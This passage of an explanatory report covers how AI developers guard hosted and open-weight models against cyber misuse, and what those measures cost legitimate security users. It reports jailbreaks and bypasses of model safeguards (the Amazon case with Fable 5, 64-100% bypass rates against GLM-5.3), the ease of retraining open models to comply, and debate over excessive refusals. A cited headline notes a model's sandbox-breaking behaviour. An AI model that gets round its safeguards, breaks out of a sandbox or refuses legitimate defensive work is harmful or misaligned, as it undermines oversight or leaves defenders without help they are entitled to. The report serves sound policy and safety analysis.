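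The lack of publicly reported cases is better evidence against widespread use than against occasional use. If 100 attackers had used these models, and each had an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one case became public would be over 99%. But the true chance of exposure could be far below 5%, so the models' limited usefulness to attackers is still the stronger reason to doubt that they contributed much to real attacks. By the time AI-written exploits began to appear in threat reports, attackers also had access to much better models.

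## What can a company do to prevent misuse of a model it hosts?

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, automatically block suspicious requests and answers, ban users who abuse the model, and limit its riskiest abilities to users the company has vetted. Each measure stops some attackers but also hinders some defenders.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, groups developers' current safeguards into five practices. Developers filter the model's training data, then train the model further, for example to refuse harmful requests. They test the model before release, which helps them decide how to release it and which safeguards to add. While people use the model, they monitor that use and control access.

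There is little evidence on how well these safeguards work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that they do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that developers vary widely in how much they share about them. Most public information about Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards comes from the companies themselves.

### The same request from a tester and an attacker

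A penetration tester and a criminal who want to break into the same web server need the same code. The tester has the server owner's permission, but the company hosting the model can't confirm that from the request alone.

Even a milder request can be ambiguous. "Find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), could come from a programmer about to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them. In most areas of AI safety, refusing by default does little harm because most people who ask for dangerous details should not have them. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) argues that cyber security is the opposite, because most of the people who ask are developers, students and defenders.

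For Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026, Anthropic divided cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the safeguards should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
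| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Writing exploits is in the second row, alongside work that security professionals do every day. Anthropic says that whether work in this category is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and what authorisation they have.

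The boundary between the two middle rows depends on what other models can do, so it moves as they improve. Fable 5 might refuse to look for a certain kind of flaw, and its successor might look for it a year later because rival models could by then find it too. This approach measures marginal uplift against current models, so it carries the same risk that companies will lower their standards together.

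### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, a developer trains the model on dangerous requests so it learns to decline them. OpenAI began training specifically for cyber security with GPT-5.2 and expanded its safeguards with the next models, according to the company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

This works best when the request itself reveals a harmful purpose, such as stealing credentials (OpenAI's example). It works less well on ambiguous requests, and users can sometimes get around it by rewording a request.

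Refusal training also affects legitimate users, because the tendency to refuse is built into the model that everyone uses. GPT-5, for example, refused most of Chen and colleagues' requests for exploits, though their research was legitimate. OpenAI fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-5.4 for defenders, called GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refuses fewer of their requests.

### Screening requests and answers

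A classifier is a smaller AI system that runs alongside the model and checks for dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Because the classifier checks answers too, it may catch a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent. The classifier is separate from the main model, so the company can replace it without retraining that model.

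Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, and people can deliberately trick them. Anthropic distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of harmful behaviours. It thinks making any model completely resistant to bypasses is probably impossible.

A narrow bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to the suspension of two models in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of this, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

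Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of a bypass. The rating depends on how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could discover the technique. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, as the Amazon case probably would.

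### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these the "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The cost depends heavily on how rare misuse is. If r is the share of requests that are malicious, t the share of malicious requests that the classifier blocks and f the share of legitimate ones that it blocks by mistake, then

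share of blocked requests that are malicious = rt ÷ (rt + (1 − r)f).

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company receives one million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A standard classifier blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. A wider safety margin raises these rates to 99% and 20%. A more accurate classifier blocks 90% of the malicious requests and only 1% of the legitimate ones.

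| Classifier | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Wider safety margin | 990 | 199,800 | 0.5% |
| More accurate | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

Even the most accurate of the three blocks about 11 legitimate requests for every malicious one, because legitimate requests are so much more common.

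Widening the margin blocks another 90 malicious requests and another 149,850 legitimate ones, or 1,665 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That ratio would be far too high for a spam filter, but it could be reasonable for a model that writes working exploits if one successful attack on a hospital does more harm than thousands of interrupted coding sessions.

### Scale's test of six models

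In September 2026, Scale tested how often six models would help with cyber misuse, and its staff published the results in November. The test used 1,849 prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

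The leading open-weight model did worst, producing violations on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1% (at most 18 prompts).

Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it benefits if customers think the problem is serious. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. A bigger limitation is that the published violation rates do not show how many legitimate requests each model refused, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. Oathout and colleagues address this in their red-teaming by counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They also write the same topic in four ways to test whether a model becomes more cautious as a request becomes riskier.

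The figures also do not separate the effect of refusal training from that of any classifiers. Each prompt was a single message, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until the company notices.

### Monitoring and banning accounts

Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, and a company can use what it finds to ban an account. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is malicious and that the standard classifier from the invented example flags 90% of malicious users' requests and 5% of everyone else's. Each flag then multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. If the flags are independent, the probability rises quickly for a user whose first requests are all flagged:

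| Flags in a row | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 85% |

A penetration tester may ask for exploits all day, though, so the flags on a tester's account are not independent. Counting flags helps separate attackers from ordinary programmers, but it is much less useful for telling attackers from testers. Investigators need other evidence to do that, such as stolen data or a target that has not agreed to a test.

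Monitoring often works too late to prevent all the harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a commentary mainly about biology, calls it encouraging that Anthropic disrupted the misuse in every case in its September 2026 threat report and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. But that report could include only misuse Anthropic had noticed, and Anthropic says the activist it calls GTG-50029 broke into at least 14 organisations. A banned attacker can also move to another company's model.

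The main drawback of monitoring is the loss of privacy, because a company has to keep conversations in order to review them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a consultancy's analysis, discusses a 30-day window for retaining data and warns that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". The executive order it cites concerns companies sharing models with the government before release, which is quite different from sharing users' conversations. But a business with confidential code may reasonably object to the retention itself. OpenAI says it may limit access to its more permissive cyber models for customers whose data it does not retain. It also has less visibility when customers use its models through another company's platform.

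### Project Glasswing

If a request does not show who is asking, the company can check the person instead. Anthropic (2026) began with a very small group when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

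Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

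Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and 75 had been patched. It said the number was low because most reports were recent, its count had probably missed some patches, and maintainers already had too much work, with some even asking it to slow down.

The May totals for flaws of all severities come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported far more flaws.

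| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it can find candidate flaws much faster than people can check them. It had 37,966 findings in total, many of which had not reached maintainers. The share of reported flaws with a known patch had doubled, but only to one in eight.

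In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

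The figures of 217 and 629 are compatible. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 629 findings had a published patch and that 217 of those were marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list. Neither figure includes fixes that partners made in their own software. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

The burden on maintainers is harder to dispute. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still needed assessment. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are real, a figure that counts duplicates as real, but Cornelißen notes that it covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total.

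VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. At the 1.4% rate VulnCheck found for vulnerabilities in general, the expected number would be about six. The difference is small, and it could be explained by defenders having addressed these flaws before attackers could exploit them.

How much misuse Glasswing prevented depends on the software. Mozilla used its head start to repair Firefox, but many open-source projects did not get the same benefit. The head start was also short, since by May GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Companies can move faster with their own code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, using a publicly available model.

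### One model with two levels of access

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its strongest models in pairs. The current pair, released on 9 November, is Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cyber security and biology and is open to all users. Organisations with a beneficial use in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

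Applicants in cyber security go through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access starting in October, so a security team can apply for the level that fits its work. Todd writes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the new levels merged the older programme with Glasswing.

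Verification also reduces the number of false alarms from the standard classifier. In the invented example, if half of the legitimate requests moved to a verified programme, the classifier would block 24,975 legitimate requests instead of 49,950 and still stop the 900 malicious ones.

A check on identity or employment cannot show what somebody will do later. One member of GTG-10007, the group that used Claude to attack about 50 organisations, had interned at a security company. Honest people can also fail the check or never apply, especially if they work alone or are still learning.

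A company can also give defenders a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a security alert or a suggested patch. Users cannot ask for an exploit. This looks like a good compromise for a company that only wants its code repaired, but it is of little use to a tester who needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Some risk remains because a patch can help an attacker work out the flaw it repairs, as Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008.

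### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity through an automated process, and approved users face fewer safeguards when they do defensive work. They must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

In April, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and add levels for people who give more proof that they are defenders. The highest levels get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can also analyse compiled programs without their source code. Because the model is more permissive, OpenAI first offered it only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

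Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and contrasts it with Anthropic's approach. OpenAI wants objective criteria and automated checks because it doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The two companies' approaches differed sharply in April, when Anthropic was choosing a few dozen partners. They had become more alike by the autumn, when Anthropic was taking applications at three levels and the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused to write proof-of-concept exploits.

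### Complaints about refusals

Many users have complained that Fable's safeguards are too broad. Anthropic acknowledges the complaints and treats them as a sign that the safeguards are strong. It adds that government and private testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal bypass. Only the testing is relevant evidence, because a classifier that blocked the wrong requests would draw just as many complaints.

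In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected the false alarms to frustrate people but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. OpenAI also concedes that restrictions have long caused friction for people working in good faith, and presents verified access as the remedy. Oathout and colleagues object that some refusals hinder these people without any benefit. A port scanner, for example, is a common tool that checks which services a computer offers. If a model will not explain how one works, the developer loses help and an attacker turns to a more permissive model.

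According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, early tests of Fable 5.2, the newest version, showed a 55% drop in blocked requests, and Anthropic says the protection is no weaker than before. If the classifier misses no more attacks than before, the whole reduction benefits legitimate users. But it would not end the complaints, because with the same reduction in the invented example, the standard classifier would still block about 24 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

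## What can be done when the model or the training data is public?

Once a model or dataset is public, nobody can take it back. The developer cannot monitor or block requests to a downloaded copy, or ban its users. Developers can make a model less dangerous before they release it, and defenders can fix the software that attackers would target, but both approaches have serious limits.

### The researchers' case for publishing

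The groups that trained CodeBERT-era models on exploits mostly published their data and code. Liguori and colleagues, for example, list the release of their shellcode dataset among the contributions of the 2022 study. They argue that research on exploits helps defenders because it shows analysts how attackers take advantage of a flaw and gives vendors and users a reason to patch it. *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information* repeats this argument and adds that writing exploits by hand is a bottleneck for security analysts.

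*ExploitGen* describes benign uses of exploit code, and the PowerShell study draws mostly on security teams' tools, but neither limits who can use the published results.

The argument about patching also applies poorly to these models. A proof of concept pressures a vendor to patch because it shows that a particular flaw is real. Shellcode runs only after an attacker has exploited a flaw, so a shellcode generator gives vendors no new reason to patch. It mainly saves defenders time writing tests, and it can save attackers the same time.

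On balance, releasing the 2021 and 2022 datasets seems to have added little risk, because their shellcode came from public databases. The researchers did add English descriptions and a way to train models on them. The 2022 study also prints one complete shellcode with an explanation beside each step, which makes the code much easier to learn from, whether the student means well or not. But an attacker who only wants to run a published program does not need the explanation.

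Published data remains usable, so someone could now fine-tune a much stronger model on the same pairs. That would probably add little, because the strongest models already write whole exploits without such training.

*Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information* discusses users who train their own generator and are therefore not bound by a provider's usage policy.

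### What publication rules can control

GitHub's 2021 policy on proofs of concept is broad enough to allow a dataset built from published exploits. GitHub can still restrict content if attackers are using the site to deliver it in an ongoing attack. But a dataset or model may contribute to an attack years later, on a computer that has no connection with GitHub.

Security conferences can step in before publication. USENIX Security, one of the largest, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work. It also expects them to share their data and code unless they can justify holding something back. For exploit research, these two demands can conflict.

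One compromise is gated release, in which researchers give the data only to people they have vetted. Another is staged release, in which a small group gets access first and everyone else later. Both make it harder for other researchers to check published results. Yang and colleagues could test ExploitGen on the Naples and Charlotte group's data because it was available to them, and their second result for plain CodeBERT gave readers more reason to doubt small differences between models.

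An access restriction that admitted other university groups would have kept most of this benefit, but it fails as soon as one person with access passes the data on. It would also have protected little in Shellcode_IA32, because the code was already public. The case for restricting access is stronger for data like that of Chen and colleagues, which contains complete exploits in a clearer form than the public originals.

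### The release of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, tried a staged release with a far more capable system. On 14 August 2026, it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, through practice in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights (the trained parameters) for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first.

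Z.ai publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying open weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had done so before. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

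Only the last of these protections is part of the weights. Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. Screening and monitoring work on Z.ai's own service, but people who run the model themselves can leave them out. They can also avoid Z.ai's planned restriction of the most sensitive cyber functions to vetted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the company's guardrails as temporary, in contrast to the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models that are best at exploiting flaws.

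Several organisations then tested the model or published results for it:

| Source of the result | Finding |
|---|---|
| Scores reported at launch, August | 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5; 130 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, against 247 |
| US government assessment, 17 September | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |
| Anthropic, 29 September | Exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview |
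| Irregular, October | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, 30 October | Over twice the exploit-writing ability of GLM-5.2, the previous version |

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the launch scores. They put GLM-5.3 clearly behind Mythos 5 but far ahead of GLM-5.1, which solved only four ExploitGym tasks in May. Some of the increase may come from a difference in the time limit, which was two hours in the May test.

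The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produced the US assessment. Anthropic's figures appear in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article on the dispute. A difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance, so on that test GLM-5.3 was about as good as the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

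According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the result was the best Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Completing an attack "at least once" is weak evidence of reliability, but an attacker can keep trying. The Japanese comparison, from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), is with the previous model, so it indicates the speed of progress better than it indicates what the model can do.

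### Anthropic's criticism and its interest in the matter

The sharpest criticism came from Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and significantly increased what malicious attackers can do.

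Anthropic competes with Z.ai and stands to gain if customers or governments come to see open models as dangerous, because it sells access to hosted models and open models usually cost less to use. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes the report as part of a wider dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models.

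CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable, so Anthropic's conflict of interest does not undermine the claim about the model's abilities. The bypass rates should be treated with more caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques and had good reason to prepare its own models for them. Amazon researchers had found a narrow way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards three months earlier.

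The finding that GLM's safeguards are weak has independent support, though. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI called the previous model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". That model would help with exploits, and users running it themselves could get around its safeguards. In a joint evaluation with British testers, published by NIST, CAISI found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another company's model, also allowed it to help develop exploits as an agent. Kimi K3 was well behind the best models. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

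Z.ai stresses defence in its account of GLM-5.3, saying the model is better at finding flaws than at the deeper work of exploiting them, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The launch scores fit this, since GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a test of finding known vulnerabilities but trailed Mythos 5 on both tests of exploit writing. Z.ai's description of the model's strengths is fair, but it does not address the criticism of the safeguards.

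Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected to the criticism for a different reason. On 6 October, more than a month after the release, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

The lack of reports is weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in particular, because no company sees what people do with a private copy. It is better evidence against an immediate disaster, since victims would have noticed one whichever model was behind it. The NCSC has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which fits the timing of Anthropic's warning but does not establish that GLM-5.3 was the cause.

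### What defenders gain from an open model

Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. At launch, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, though some of these vulnerabilities may not have been fixed.

With an open model, a company can scan confidential code on its own machines, without letting a provider keep a record of it. A penetration tester is also less likely to meet a refusal. A government order cut off users of Fable 5 in June, but no order can switch off a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is political, that they help prevent a few companies from gaining too much power.

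Attackers get most of the same advantages. A criminal whom Claude refused in May could turn only to much weaker open models. By September, the open model GLM-5.3 performed close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test. Safeguards on a hosted model now prevent less harm from attacks that GLM-5.3 can also carry out, but they still matter for attacks that require a stronger model.

Running GLM-5.3 privately takes far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. The model has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone take up 320 gigabytes. That would deter a casual beginner, but organised criminals could rent machines with enough memory.

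National rules cannot undo such a release either. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. It also concluded that the United States had no open alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Its recommendations include building one and finding out where the Chinese models are running. If American companies alone stopped releasing capable open models, attackers could still use GLM-5.3, and defenders would have fewer models to choose from.

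### Filtering the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to use a dangerous ability but leaves the ability in place. By filtering the training data, a developer tries to stop the model from gaining the ability, so there is less for someone else to unlock.

The CodeBERT experiments suggest that filtering the pretraining data would only briefly prevent a model from generating simple exploit code, because anyone with a small dataset could restore that ability. CodeBERT's pretraining data contained no assembly, yet fine-tuning on about 3,100 pairs was enough for it to translate most of the assembly intents in *EVIL*.

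Harder skills may be more difficult to restore. Even after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on complete exploits, it remained far behind o3, a much stronger model, on remote code execution. Neither experiment tested filtering, but together they suggest that a small amount of new data can teach a model the notation of exploits more easily than the reasoning behind them.

But a filter cannot easily remove that reasoning, because much of it is ordinary programming skill, as Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests. Removing everything that contributes to it would produce a poor programming assistant. An agent with internet access could also look up some of what the filter removed.

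An easier precaution is to leave cyber training out of the public version of a model, as Z.ai could have done with GLM-5.3, which it deliberately trained on cyber tasks. Nobody has published a comparison showing how much less capable the model would have been without that training, and it would also have been less useful to defenders who wanted help finding bugs.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

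Developers can also try to build refusals that survive further training, though open models have so far been weak in this respect. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

Even a much stronger safeguard only has to be removed once when the weights are public, because the person who removes it can upload the modified copy for others to use. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of removing it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99%. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the most skilled attackers, who have unlimited attempts on their own machines. On a hosted service, the company can repair a bypass for everyone, as Anthropic did after the Amazon case. With public weights, releasing a safer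 version later doesn't help, because attackers can keep the old one.

Stronger safeguards could still delay misuse and stop people who would not look for a modified copy. The delay may be useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Project Glasswing gave its partners a head start of roughly that length.

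### Patching faster

Fixing a flaw protects against every model, whoever made it and whatever its safeguards. If users install a patch W days after its release and attackers need x days to turn it into an exploit, users are exposed for W − x days, or not at all if x is larger than W. The table compares the median of 22 days for human experts with Mythos Preview's half-day for eight Firefox flaws.

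| Time to write the exploit | Patch installed after 30 days | After 7 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 8 days exposed | 0 | 0 |
| Half a day | 29.5 days exposed | 6.5 | 0.5 |

An organisation that installed patches within a week used to be safe from a typical attacker who developed an exploit by studying the patch. To be nearly as safe from an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview, it has to install them within a day. That is difficult for a hospital or factory that has to test each update first.

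Writing in Lawfare about a future in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, one commentator argues that governments should concentrate less on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and private systems. The best evidence that this would help comes from the NCSC, which says standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks since September. The commentator calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". They probably can't be kept away forever, but a delay of a few months can still be useful if defenders use it to fix flaws.

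Defenders have not always been able to fix flaws quickly. Repairs to the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, for example, were slow. Installing patches faster doesn't help when a flaw has no patch yet, or when an old device's maker no longer supports it. Publishing patches sooner can even help attackers if users are slow to install them.
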